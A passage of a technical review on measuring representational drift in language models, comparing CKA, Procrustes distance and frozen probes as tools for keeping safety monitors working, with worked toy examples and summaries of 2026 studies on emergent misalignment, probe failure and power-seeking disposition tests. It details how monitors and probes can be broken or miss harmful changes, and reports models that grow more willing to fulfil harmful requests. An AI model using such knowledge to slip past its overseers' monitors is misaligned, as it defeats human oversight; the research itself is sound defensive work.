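Using behaviour to validate a measure assumes that behaviour and representation vary together. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied this assumption in two-layer linear networks, which are simple enough to analyse exactly, and in simulations of nonlinear ones. They found that networks can behave similarly without having similar representations, and vice versa.

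Model A, with its topic and harm neurons, illustrates both cases. If we add a third neuron with activations 9·u3 and set all its outgoing weights to zero, the outputs stay the same, but CKA between the two versions is only 0.11 because the unused neuron accounts for most of the variance. For the opposite case, suppose the next layer uses the harm neuron to determine whether the model refuses a request. If we take two identical copies of this model and reverse the sign of that one outgoing weight in one of them, that copy refuses the harmless requests and accepts the harmful ones, but CKA between the copies in this layer is still 1.

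Models with similar representations can behave differently even if the measure works perfectly. *ReSi* acknowledges that this can confound its tests. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) uses linear CKA to compare all 91 pairs of 14 language models, and describes models that agree on representations but disagree on reasoning.

However, not every internal arrangement is equally likely. Braun and colleagues found that tolerance of noisy inputs does not restrict a network's representation to what the task needs, and neither does low error on new data. Tolerance of noise in the weights does. Suppose that one output reads model A's layer, and that small independent errors with variance σ² affect its incoming weights. Summed over the four prompts, the expected squared error in the output is σ² times the sum of the squared activations:

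- 10σ² for model A
- 10σ² for any rotated copy of it
- 91σ² with the unused neuron
- 109σ² if the harm neuron's activations are ten times as large

Shrinking all the activations would not avoid the problem, because the outgoing weights would have to grow and would then amplify errors from earlier layers. A network that tolerates errors in its weights can therefore have few unused or greatly stretched patterns, but it can still rotate its patterns. This supports using CKA and Procrustes distance for networks trained under pressure to tolerate such errors. It also explains how behaviour and representation can be correlated in practice without either determining the other.

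A strong correlation with behaviour therefore shows that the measure picks up internal differences that tend to accompany behavioural ones in the population of models tested. It doesn't show that the measure is right about two models that reach the same answers in different ways, because the behavioural data can't distinguish them. If a measure gives such a pair a low similarity score, the benchmark counts this as an error, even when the score is correct.

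Testing more kinds of behaviour reduces the problem. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* treats representational similarity as the limiting case of functional similarity, in which the task is to reconstruct the entire input. Two models can agree on a less demanding task if both keep the information it needs, so they may differ in what else they keep. The 20 datasets used by Bo and colleagues are better evidence than a single accuracy figure, but they still demand far less than full reconstruction.

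### Benchmarks and requirements

Some benchmark results were predictable from the formulas. For example, CKA weights patterns by their squared variance, so it is slow to detect the loss of weak components. The formula could not show whether those components mattered to a language model, so Ding and colleagues established this by measuring how much probe accuracy fell when the components were removed.

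CKA's rank among measures changes between language, vision and graphs, so a benchmark result, unlike a proof, may not carry over to new models. But several very different measures can meet the same requirements, and a benchmark with suitable models can then help to choose between them. A benchmark can also reveal that a requirement was badly chosen. For example, if measures that ignore the size of activations repeatedly miss a change that matters, the analyst should reconsider whether size is irrelevant.

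The most informative tests make a known change to a system, as the ecologists did in their insecticide experiment. *ReSi* changes labels and shortcuts, and Bertram and colleagues change how neurons are organised. Researchers can then judge a measure against a standard that doesn't depend on behaviour alone, although they still have to check that training produced the intended internal difference.

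An analyst interested in behaviour could compare it directly, without measuring representations. Ding and colleagues discuss an earlier proposal to define dissimilarity as the difference in accuracy on a few probing tasks. They object that a few probes can miss differences. The HANS result supports this objection, because activations on ordinary sentences carried some information about failures that ordinary accuracy did not reveal. A representational measure is most useful for behaviour that nobody has tested yet, but its accuracy is also hardest to check in those cases.

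Bo and colleagues want a measure to avoid reporting high similarity between models that behave very differently. They accept low similarity between models that behave alike, because large networks can produce the same outputs in different ways. The correlations in these studies penalise both kinds of disagreement equally. A test closer to their aim would take the pairs of models that a measure rates as most similar and count how many behave differently.

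## Which invariances does the detection of representational drift require?

Researchers often track drift by computing CKA between one reference checkpoint and each later one. *VLA-Trace* (2026), a study of models that control robots, averages this score across all layers and treats a high value as evidence that further training preserved the representation. The score's usefulness depends on what the overseer wants to know. Checking that a model still separates harmful requests from harmless ones requires a different measure from checking that a previously trained probe still works.

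### Four questions about a changed model

Suppose an overseer trains a linear probe to detect a property in one checkpoint, and the model then changes. The overseer might ask whether the frozen probe still works, whether a retrained probe could recover the property, whether the model's computation has changed, or whether the probe can be transferred to a different model.

Each question assumes a different reader of the activations. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* rejects a universal similarity measure for this reason and leaves users to choose the kind of reader that fits their application. That choice determines the invariances, because the measure should ignore changes that don't affect the reader's result and detect all others.

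| Question | Reader of the activations | Changes to ignore | Changes to register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the frozen probe still work? | The old weights and threshold | Any that keep every prompt on the same side of the threshold | Swaps, rotations, shifts and losses that move prompts across it |
| Could a retrained probe recover the property? | The best new linear probe | Invertible linear transformations and translations | Loss of the property from every linear readout |
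| Has the computation changed? | The model's own later layers | Any that the later weights undo | Any that alter the later layers' results |
| Can the probe be carried to a different model? | The old probe, after a fitted map between the models | Any difference that the map can undo | Loss of the directions that the probe needs |

The frozen probe multiplies each prompt's activations by a weight vector w and flags the prompt if the resulting score passes a threshold. If an update turns the activations X into XA + 1tᵀ, the scores change from Xw to XAw + (t·w)1. They stay the same for all possible activations if and only if Aw = w and t·w = 0. Rotations around w therefore leave the scores unchanged, as do stretches and shifts at right angles to w, and even the removal of every direction except w.

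This condition matches none of the standard invariances. CKA, Procrustes distance and CCA are all invariant to some changes that make the probe fail, and all can change greatly even when the probe still works.

### A frozen probe on model A

Model A's probe flags a prompt as harmful if neuron 2 is positive. The table shows four changes to the model. CCA is the mean squared canonical correlation, and the retrained probe is the best linear probe for the same four prompts.

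| Change | CKA | Procrustes similarity | CCA | Frozen probe | Retrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Swap the two neurons | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| (b) Add 2 to neuron 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| (c) Replace harm (u2) with question form (u3) | 0.988 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 50% | 75% |
| (d) Replace topic (u1) with question form (u3) | 0.012 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 100% | 100% |

After the swap, neuron 2 separates chemistry from computing. The frozen probe flags both chemistry prompts and neither computing prompt, so it is right half the time. A retrained probe uses neuron 1 instead and makes no errors. If the sign of neuron 2 were reversed instead of the neurons being swapped, the frozen probe would get every prompt wrong while all three measures stayed at 1.

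Adding 2 to neuron 2 puts the harmful prompts at 2.5 and the harmless ones at 1.5, so the probe flags everything. Centring removes the shift, so the three measures don't detect it. The change in AUC, the main statistic in Duan's benchmark, would also miss the failure, because AUC depends only on how the probe ranks the prompts and would stay at 1. Raising the threshold to 2 repairs the probe without any new weights.

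Real models show similar shifts. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) fine-tuned a model against a frozen probe, and harmful examples moved across the probe's boundary but remained separable from harmless ones. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) recovered part of a frozen probe's lost accuracy by moving only its threshold, so a shift probably explains only part of the loss.

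In (c), the two prompts about computing each move by 1 along neuron 2. This is twice their distance from the threshold, so both end up on the wrong side. In the resulting model, B, no linear probe can classify all the prompts correctly. A nonlinear probe could, because the product of the two neurons' activations is positive for the harmful prompts and negative for the harmless ones. A claim that a property has disappeared from a layer therefore needs to specify the kind of probe.

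An overseer who investigated the lowest CKA scores first would start with (d), where the harm probe works perfectly, and would never look at (a) or (b).

A partial rotation can reduce a frozen probe's accuracy as much as a swap. Suppose training gradually rotates model A's activations, so that neuron 2 picks up some of the topic pattern, which is three times as strong as the harm pattern. Beyond about 18 degrees, where the tangent of the angle is 1/3, topic outweighs harm in neuron 2 and the probe's accuracy falls to 50%. If the topic variance were 100 instead of 9, about 6 degrees would be enough. Probes that read weak patterns are therefore especially easy to break by rotation. This is consistent with Duan's suggestion, which Duan did not test, that probes for personal information are fragile partly because they read low-variance directions.

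Which changes matter also depends on the overseer's procedure. Duan repairs frozen probes by running the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, fitting a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applying the old probe to the mapped activations. On model A, this map would reverse the swap in (a) and subtract the 2 in (b). In (c), the best linear map would return zero for neuron 2 on every prompt, because nothing in the new layer correlates with harm. An overseer who always refits the map before using the probe therefore needs to be warned only about losses like the one in (c), not about swaps and shifts.

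### When retraining is not enough

Training a new probe on labelled prompts is the most direct test of whether a property is still linearly readable. CCA has suitable invariances, but it averages over all directions, so it gives (c) and (d) the same score. A retrained probe may still fail because it had too few labelled examples, and its success doesn't show that the model uses the property. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, trained a small language model to keep chosen words readable by a probe, and found that replacing the activations that carried them barely changed the model's behaviour.

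The earlier example of a reversed outgoing weight showed that no measure applied to one layer alone can determine whether the model's computation has changed. The overseer also has to compare XW, the input to the next layer. Suppose the next layer takes input only from model A's harm neuron, with a weight of 1. XW stays equal to u2 if training swaps the neurons together with their outgoing weights, but becomes 3·u1 if training swaps only the neurons. This layer's activations are the same in both cases. In a transformer, many later components use the same activations, so a complete check would have to cover them all. Comparing outputs is easier, but it covers only the behaviour that the prompts elicit.

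Braun and colleagues show how much a representation can change while the computation stays the same. They derived all the weight settings that let a two-layer linear network solve its task, then simulated a random walk through these solutions. The network's outputs on the training data never changed, but a linear decoder fitted at the start soon failed. When restricted to the solutions with the smallest weights, the walk can only rotate or reflect the representation, so CKA would remain at 1. When the solutions were less constrained, RSA scores fluctuated unpredictably. In a nonlinear digit classifier, they rearranged the activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing any predicted class in the training set.

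Using a probe on a different model requires a map between the two models' activations, since the models may have different numbers of neurons. Model D, whose patterns mix topic and harm, has a CKA of only 0.61 with model A, but A's probe classifies all four prompts correctly after the best rotation of D onto A. Model B has a CKA of 0.988 with A, but no linear map can make A's probe work on it. Whether a probe transfers depends on how well the new model's activations predict the probe's original scores. CKA averages over all directions, so it can overestimate or underestimate how well a probe will transfer.

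The measure should also allow the same kinds of map that the transfer method uses. In Dingeto's small models, probes lost accuracy when moved between models or checkpoints. A rotation recovered only about half of that loss, while a map that also made non-orthogonal changes of rank 16 to 64 recovered nearly all of it. Procrustes distance would count those non-orthogonal changes as differences, although the fitted map can undo them.

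### Two checkpoints share their neurons

The neurons of two checkpoints of one model correspond one to one, unlike those of separately trained models. Neuron 2 in the later checkpoint occupies the same position as before, and its weights are the old weights plus the updates made since. Sweeney's finding that fine-tuned models keep at least 96% of their coordinates in place suggests that this correspondence is usually meaningful. The analyst can then subtract one checkpoint's matrix from the other's without first aligning them by rotation. Such alignment may remove the change that broke the probe.

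Ecologists who survey one site repeatedly also keep the columns fixed. In Legendre's temporal index, both surveys list the same species in the same order. Suppose a wood has 90 oaks and 10 birches in the first survey, and 10 oaks and 90 birches in the second. The Bray–Curtis dissimilarity is 0.8. Reordering the species to get the best match would reduce it to zero and hide the replacement of oaks by birches. A drift score that ignores permutations would likewise miss two neurons swapping their responses.

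The comparison with species is imperfect because a birch can't become another species, but training can change what a neuron responds to. This is a reason to keep the axes fixed when a monitor reads particular neurons, since the monitor's weights don't adjust when a role moves to a different neuron.

The analyst can use both approaches, because the fixed-axis distance contains the aligned one. Let x̄ and ȳ be the average activations at the two checkpoints, and X₀ and Y₀ the centred matrices. Then

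‖X − Y‖² = n‖x̄ − ȳ‖² + 2(‖X₀ᵀY₀‖∗ − tr X₀ᵀY₀) + min ‖X₀ − Y₀Q‖²

where the minimum is over all rotations and reflections Q. The first term is the shift. The second is the part of the change that the best rotation or reflection removes, and the last is the squared raw Procrustes distance. The table gives these terms for the four changes to model A, with the squared change in the frozen probe's scores in the last column.

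| Change | Shift | Removed by rotation | Remainder | Total | Change in probe scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Neurons swapped | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| (b) 2 added to neuron 2 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| (c) Harm replaced | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (d) Topic replaced | 0 | 0 | 18 | 18 | 0 |

Fixed axes reveal (a) and (b). They don't help much with (c), which has the smallest total even though it is the only change that a retrained linear probe can't fully overcome. Strong patterns dominate this distance, as they do CKA. Only the last column separates (d) from the changes that break the probe, and calculating it requires knowing which direction the probe uses.

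Measuring how far each prompt's activations move can guarantee that the frozen probe's decisions are unchanged. Every prompt in model A is 0.5 from the probe's boundary, so a prompt whose activations move less than that cannot cross it. No rotation-invariant measure can provide this guarantee, because a swap can change the probe's decisions and still leave such measures at a perfect score.

*The Geometric Canary* (Raju, 2026) also criticises CKA and Procrustes distance for ignoring rotations. One of the family of stability measures it proposes splits a layer's neurons into random halves and checks whether both halves arrange the prompts alike, so it depends on the axes. But the paper's drift experiments use a different formula, one minus the Spearman correlation between two models' tables of cosine distances. Rotation does not change cosine distances, so this drift score would also miss the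 swap in (a). A more likely reason it registers more drift than CKA is that it uses ranks, which give small differences more weight, as they did for models A and B.

Aligned and fixed-axis scores can differ substantially. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) measured both in networks trained on a series of tasks. In the later stages of the networks, CKA was about 0.68–0.80 after 19 further tasks, while the correlation between an input's old and new activations had fallen substantially. The arrangement of inputs was more stable than the activations, so a frozen probe's inputs would change more than CKA indicates.

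### False alarms from fixed axes

Requiring fixed axes has a serious drawback, because many changes that move the activations are harmless. For example, one earlier change multiplied the activation of model A's harm neuron by ten and divided its outgoing weights by ten. The frozen probe still classifies every prompt correctly, since no activation changes sign. Yet the squared fixed-axis distance is 81, about four times the value for the swap that disables the probe. The change in probe scores is also 81, so measuring only along the probe's direction doesn't prevent this false alarm. To avoid it, the overseer has to check whether any prompt crossed the threshold.

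*Safety Anchor* (2026) provides evidence that the distance a model's activations move during training is a poor guide to how dangerous the change is. Benign training moved a model's activations further, in straight-line distance, than training that restored harmful behaviour. An overseer who stopped any run with a large distance would stop the benign run and could miss the harmful one.

This is a strong argument against using a fixed-axis distance to measure how unsafe a model has become, but a weaker one against using it to check whether existing monitors still work. A swap with compensating weights is harmless to the model's users, but it breaks the frozen probe, so an alarm about the probe would be correct. The sensible response to such an alarm is to retest the probe before drawing any conclusion about the model.

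If labelled prompts are available, the overseer can run the frozen probe on them instead of using a drift measure. A drift measure is more useful when labels are scarce, when there are too many probes to retest after every update, or when the overseer is concerned about properties nobody has built a probe for. In the last case, there is no probe direction to check, so the overseer needs a general measure and must accept more false alarms.

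### Four proposed requirements

The following requirements for drift measures are this report's proposal, based on the examples above, and not an established standard. Some of them can't be proved from a formula, as invariance to rotation can, because they concern how the overseer uses the measure.

1. **Sensitivity to weak directions that matter.** The overseer names the important properties in advance. To test the measure, the overseer replaces the pattern for one property with noise of equal variance in a copy of the activations, and checks that the score clearly changes. CKA falls by only 0.012 when model A loses its harm pattern, so it would fail this test unless harmless updates changed it even less. Passing the test provides no assurance about properties that nobody named.

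2. **A known null.** Shuffling the prompts shows what score two unrelated representations would get, but nobody doubts that two checkpoints of one model are related. The overseer needs to know how much the score changes after a harmless update of similar size, and can estimate this by fine-tuning several copies of the model on benign data. In Legendre's insecticide experiment, where untreated ditches also changed between surveys, the test did not count a dissimilarity of 0.62 in one treated ditch as exceptional.

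3. **Accumulation over time.** Suppose every update adds 0.1 to model A's neuron 2. Each step is only a fifth of the distance to the threshold, but after six updates the frozen probe flags both harmless prompts. The overseer should therefore compare each checkpoint with the one on which the probe was trained, as well as with its immediate predecessor. If only successive comparisons are available, the measure must satisfy the triangle inequality. It must also register shifts, because a centred distance would be zero at every step in this example.

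4. **A stated prompt set.** The prompts must stay the same from one checkpoint to the next. As in any comparison, they should cover each important property without confounds, and the overseer should report results by type of prompt. In Raju's comparison of base and instruction-tuned models, the rank-based score showed 2.37 times as much drift as CKA on factual statements, but only 1.44 times as much on instructions. The same applies to layers, because an average can hide a local change. If CKA falls to 0.5 in one of 32 layers and stays at 1 in the others, the average is still 0.98.

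## How well have representation measures detected drift in language models?

Most of the direct evidence about drift in language models dates from 2026. Researchers have tested whether old probes still work, measured how far whole representations move, and followed a few chosen directions during training. They have rarely tried several methods on the same models, so numbers from different studies are hard to compare.

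### Frozen probes after an update

Duan tested frozen probes on six layers each of Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model updates included five kinds of quantization and seven kinds of fine-tuning. All the fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The combinations gave 2,520 comparisons of a probe before and after an update.

Fine-tuning often weakened the probes but less often made them unusable. Duan considers a probe unusable if its AUC is below 0.70 after the update, which happened in 13.75% of the fine-tuning comparisons and none of the 840 quantization comparisons. The results also depended on what the probe detected. The figures below combine fine-tuning and quantization.

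| Property | Median AUC before the update | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.85 | 57% | 28% |
| Harmful requests | 0.95 | 36% | 4% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | 21% | 4% |
| Unsafe requests among safe lookalikes | 0.99 | 8% | 0% |

The probes for personal information started with the lowest AUC, and two of the seven fine-tuning conditions trained the models to remove personal information from text.

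AUC can understate the damage to a monitor that must raise few false alarms. At a threshold that allows false alarms on 1% of ordinary prompts, the probes' median detection rate for high-stakes prompts fell by 12 percentage points, although their median AUC fell by only 0.014.

The 2,520 comparisons provide much less evidence than 2,520 independent ones would. Each probe has five versions trained on overlapping samples of the same data. Three of the fine-tuning conditions merge the added weights of three others into the model, and almost exactly the same probes failed whether or not the weights were merged.

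Retraining recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC in the 42 cases where Duan tried it. In a separate set of 216 cases, 111 needed repair, and the map fitted on unlabelled prompts repaired all of them by Duan's criterion, which required it to recover at least half of the lost AUC or bring the AUC above 0.70. For personal information, the AUC was 0.855 before the update and 0.853–0.861 after repair. Random rotations and maps fitted on mismatched prompts made the probes worse.

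Duan also predicted which probes would fail, using only information available before the update. The predictions ranked failures better than simple averages did, but the advantage was small for a held-out model. Duan did not calculate CKA or Procrustes distance between the old and new models, so the benchmark can't show whether either would have identified the failing probes.

Bakker and Louizos repeated part of the test on two Qwen models and also found that fine-tuning did more damage than quantization. Their method of describing activations by angles to reference prompts only partly helped. One version made the probes more durable on the 3-billion-parameter model but less durable on the 7-billion-parameter one.

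The evidence on reinforcement learning is mixed. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that linear probes transfer successfully from base models to models fine-tuned on a stronger model's reasoning. It excludes models trained by reinforcement learning alone because training had barely changed the available checkpoints, with a cosine of at least 0.9998 between a prompt's activations before and after training.

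*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) found that a frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714 during reinforcement learning on coding tasks, while the score of a probe retrained at each checkpoint fell to 0.792. Retraining recovered only about half of the loss, compared with nearly all of it in Duan's fine-tuned models, so an overseer can't assume that a new probe will restore the old performance.

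### Seven directions for detecting emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, leads a model to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Nghiem and colleagues built a monitor for it in three steps:

1. They gave the original model 30 questions under instructions that either expressed or contradicted a trait, such as honesty. The difference between the average activations in the two cases is the direction for that trait. The other traits were helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility, sycophancy and confidence.
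2. At each checkpoint they ran 115 neutral prompts and measured how far the average activation had moved along each of the seven directions.
3. A regression model, fitted on earlier training runs, predicted the rate of misaligned answers from these seven numbers. The monitor flagged a checkpoint if the prediction exceeded 6%.

The monitor was tested on 468 checkpoints from 36 training runs, which used four models with 7–9 billion parameters and three datasets not used in calibration. It missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 5 of the 251 safe ones, with an AUC of 0.989. The table compares the monitor with regressions on other information from the same runs.

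| Input to the regression | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Movement along the seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Total distance moved by the average activation | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Seven principal components of the movement | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Movement along one "evil persona" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

Detection depended on which directions were used as well as how many. Seven directions for unrelated concepts, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints, and seven random directions missed 43.9%.

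The monitor uses only the average activation, so it can detect a uniform shift that CKA ignores because centring removes the average. Real training also moves the prompts' activations relative to one another, so CKA might still change. Nghiem and colleagues did not compare the monitor with CKA or Procrustes distance, so their results don't show how much of the signal either measure would miss.

A further experiment compared harmful and harmless drift. The researchers trained each model on either dangerous or safe answers to the same questions about extreme sports. Training on safe answers moved the activations 72% as far as training on dangerous ones in LLaMA, and 65% as far in Qwen. But at most 0.46% of the answers were misaligned after safe training, compared with 7.4–26.4% after dangerous training. The monitor missed 6.2% of the dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 0.9% of the safe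 ones.

The monitor gave little advance warning. Of 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised an alarm before the behaviour crossed the threshold in 4, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in 4. Its main advantage is that it uses fewer resources than a full behavioural test at every checkpoint.

It also depended heavily on calibration:

- When applied to full fine-tuning after calibration on LoRA, it missed about 22% of the dangerous checkpoints.
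- When applied to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model without recalibration, it missed all of them. Recalibration reduced this to 16.4%.
- It did not work reliably on models that were already misaligned when training began.
- When the researchers removed nearly all the datasets that had produced misalignment from the calibration data, it missed 68% of the dangerous checkpoints.

The headline result also comes from the best of three regression methods, and a simple linear method missed 16.6%.

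### Does a stability score detect more drift than CKA?

Raju reports that a rank-based stability score detects nearly twice as much change as CKA after instruction tuning, with average drift of 25.1% compared with 12.9% across 23 pairs of models with up to 7 billion parameters. However, the same percentage doesn't represent the same amount of change on both scales, as Raju's results for other changes show.

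| Change to the models | Rank-based drift | CKA drift (1 − CKA) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 0.251 | 0.129 | 1.9 |
| Random noise, level 0.05 | 0.049 | 0.032 | 1.5 |
| Random noise, level 0.50 | 0.716 | 0.430 | 1.7 |
| 4-bit quantization | 0.062 | 0.042 | 1.5 |
| Added LoRA weights, scale 0.02 | 0.095 | 0.050 | 1.9 |

The rank-based score is also 1.5 to 1.7 times as large under random noise, so most of the difference after instruction tuning comes from the scales. Reporting CKA as an angle would even reverse the comparison. A CKA of 0.871 corresponds to 29 degrees, or 33% of the maximum, which is more drift than the rank-based score shows.

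A fairer test of sensitivity compares how well the measures separate damaging changes from harmless ones when each is allowed the same number of false alarms. Raju found almost no difference between them on this test. When LoRA changes were small and hard to detect, the AUC was 0.990 for the rank-based score, 0.988 for Procrustes distance and 0.987 for CKA. In an experiment that added noise to 26 sentence-embedding models, the scores' correlations with loss of accuracy were 0.927, 0.935 and 0.937 respectively.

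The claim that the rank-based score warns earlier than CKA in 73% of models comes from these same 26 models. Raju set an alarm threshold of 5% for every measure and gradually increased the noise. The rank-based score crossed the threshold before CKA in 19 models and at the same noise level in the other seven. A score with larger values will reach a shared threshold sooner. At a noise level of 0.10, the average drift was 5.4% on the rank-based score and 3.9% on CKA, so a slightly lower threshold for CKA would have removed most of its delay.

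The comparison of false alarms has a similar weakness, because the rank-based score had fewer than Procrustes distance but not fewer than CKA. According to the paper's text, when accuracy had fallen by less than 1%, Procrustes distance raised an alarm in 44% of cases, while CKA and the rank-based score each did so in 7.3%. A figure in the paper instead gives 38.7% for Procrustes distance and 6.5% for the rank-based score.

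Raju attributes the Procrustes alarms to noise that accumulates in many weak directions. The scale of the Procrustes score probably contributes too. Doubling the noise from 0.05 to 0.10 doubled the Procrustes score, from 0.076 to 0.154, but roughly quadrupled the other two scores. Procrustes therefore grew like a distance, while the others grew like squared distances, which are much smaller for slight changes. A threshold chosen for Procrustes alone would avoid many of the false alarms. With false alarms held at 5%, Procrustes detected 85.4% of the damaging changes and the rank-based score detected 90.2%, a much smaller gap than one would expect from the alarm rates.

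Some of the drift measured between base and instruction-tuned models may also come from differences in their inputs. Raju formatted the prompts as a chat whenever a model's software supplied a chat template, so an instruction-tuned model could receive extra text that its base model did not. The pair with the least CKA drift, Pythia-1B and a version trained on deduplicated data, did not involve instruction tuning.

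### Comparing drift on harmful and harmless prompts

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, used CKA in a more targeted way. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on 10,000 reasoning examples with no harmful content. The smaller model then fulfilled 20.3% of harmful requests, up from 10.0%, and the larger model fulfilled 25.3%, up from 13.3%.

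To find the layers involved, the researchers compared each model before and after training on 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, then calculated

ratio = (1 − CKA on harmful prompts) / (1 − CKA on harmless prompts)

A ratio above 1 means that the layer changed more on the harmful prompts. The table shows four layers of the smaller model.

| Layer | Drift on harmful prompts | Drift on harmless prompts | Ratio |
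|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.024 | 0.011 | 2.21 |
| 14 | 0.071 | 0.082 | 0.87 |
| 23 | 0.181 | 0.080 | 2.27 |
| 35 | 0.541 | 0.528 | 1.02 |

An analyst who looked only at total drift would focus on layer 35, which changed almost equally on both kinds of prompt. The ratio instead points to layer 23 and its neighbours, but it is nearly as high in layer 6, where hardly anything changed. Zhu and colleagues reasonably dismiss the early layers as noise, but an automatic monitor would need a rule for when a change is too small to count. The two prompt sets may also differ in topic and style, so a ratio above 1 doesn't by itself show that the change concerns safety.

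To test whether the ratio was useful, the researchers penalised movement during training along a direction that separates refusal from compliance, but only in layers with a high ratio. In the larger model, penalising five layers reduced the harmful rate to 11.3%, but extending the penalty into layers with a ratio below 1 raised it to 19.3%. In the smaller model, penalising the seven layers first chosen reduced the rate only to 18.7%, while an expanded set of 14 reduced it to 10.0%. The ratio therefore helped to locate relevant layers, although the smaller model required a second attempt. Safety did not deteriorate in this way in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model or in two models from other families.

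The study also shows that a probe can miss a serious change. A retrained probe distinguished harmful from harmless requests with about 98% accuracy both before and after fine-tuning, although the models became almost twice as likely to fulfil harmful requests. The models still represented harmfulness but acted on it less often. A second probe, trained to predict whether a model would comply, ended up no better than always guessing the more common outcome. That change is harder to interpret because the smaller model originally refused about 91% of the requests, so the probe had little room to do better than guessing refusal every time.

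### Whole representations and chosen directions

Even an accurate measure of total drift may not show whether the change did harm. In *Geometric Drift Metrics are Insufficient*, Tonmoy (2026) made several alterations to E5, a model that represents texts for search, and tested it on two search benchmarks.

| Change to E5 | CKA with the original | MS MARCO, change in points | NFCorpus, change in points |
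|---|---|---|---|
| Training to match queries with passages | 0.884 | −2.1 | −1.4 |
| Random noise in the weights | 0.880 | −1.3 | −6.6 |
| Training to predict hidden words | 0.807 | −10.2 | −12.7 |

Tonmoy concludes that CKA doesn't distinguish these cases. This is too strong, because the change that did the most damage also had the lowest CKA. The first two rows are better evidence, since their CKA scores are almost equal but the noise did far more damage on NFCorpus.

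In an experiment with BERT, the training that caused more drift also improved search more, so an alarm based on drift alone would have flagged the more successful method. Training to match queries with passages preserved 32% of each text's nearest neighbours and improved search by 16.0 points. Training to predict hidden words, as in BERT's original training, preserved 84% and improved search by 1.2 points.

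Overall geometry can also appear almost unchanged after fine-tuning. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks. The average cosine similarity between a token's activations before and after training stayed at 0.96 or higher in every layer tested. Chopra also passed these activations through a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model, and the cosine similarity between the resulting feature activations fell as low as 0.557.

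The autoencoder sets weak features to zero, so a small movement in the activations can switch a feature on or off. The cosine of raw activations can stay high even when they change, because they all share a large constant component. The larger fall in feature similarity therefore doesn't mean that the autoencoder detected a change ten times as large. Comparing fine-tuning with random changes of the same size would show how much of the fall is specific to training.

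The autoencoder can still help identify what changed. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues argue in *Feature Drift* (2026) that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features activate instead of creating new ones. In their study of refusal, features already present in the base model came to activate on harmful instructions in the chat model, and altering these features confirmed their role in refusal. This supports tracking known features, provided the important ones exist before the update and someone has identified them.

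The baseline comparison by Nghiem and colleagues comes closest to testing the two approaches directly against each other. Total distance missed 24.0% of the dangerous checkpoints, while the trait directions missed 1.8%. The trait directions were clearly better at detecting the problem that the researchers had selected and calibrated them to detect. But Zhu and colleagues' harmfulness probe missed a change in compliance because it had learned a different distinction. Whole-representation measures don't require researchers to choose the right property, but total distance doesn't separate harmful from harmless training.

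### Behavioural tests and internal readings

A third approach is to question the model and score its answers. This also works for closed models, because it doesn't require access to activations. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, tested two models both by scoring their answers and by taking internal readings with Nghiem and colleagues' published code.

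Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B on answers to 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of answers that were subtly harmful. The main behavioural test used 30 questions, each worded six ways, to see whether the model would decline resources or autonomy that its task didn't require. Every model answered the full set twice, and its two scores typically differed by about 3 percentage points even though nothing had changed.

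The table's behavioural columns show how much Qwen's share of acceptable answers changed relative to a copy trained only on correct medical advice. The internal column shows movement along the power-seeking direction as a percentage of the movement at a harmful share of 100%.

| Harmful share of training answers | Behaviour, reasoning on | Behaviour, reasoning off | Internal reading |
|---|---|---|---|
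| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 100% |

When Qwen reasoned before answering, training data that was 75% harmful had no detectable effect on its answers. With reasoning switched off, the same model's rate of acceptable answers was 30 percentage points lower, and its internal reading had already moved most of the way. The model would therefore have passed a behavioural test in the default setting despite having changed substantially, but the internal reading would have shown the change. Llama has no separate reasoning phase, and its answers and internal readings moved together.

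The internal readings also shifted after harmless training. Training on correct medical advice moved Qwen along the power-seeking direction without worsening its behaviour on this test, and the extra shift caused by harmful answers was only about half as large. Kaplan therefore recommends comparing each fine-tuned model with one trained on similar harmless data. Readings from two training runs on the same data with different seeds also differed by up to 22% of the full shift on some traits.

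These results are compatible with the low false-alarm rate that Nghiem and colleagues reported. Kaplan examined movement along each trait separately, whereas Nghiem and colleagues' monitor combined all seven traits and learned from examples which combinations accompany misalignment. Benign training can shift a model far along one trait without producing one of those combinations.

An average behavioural score can also hide a local change. In Kaplan's preliminary test of seven dispositions, harmful training lowered the overall score by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but acceptable answers about self-interest fell by about 18 points.

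### What these studies leave untested

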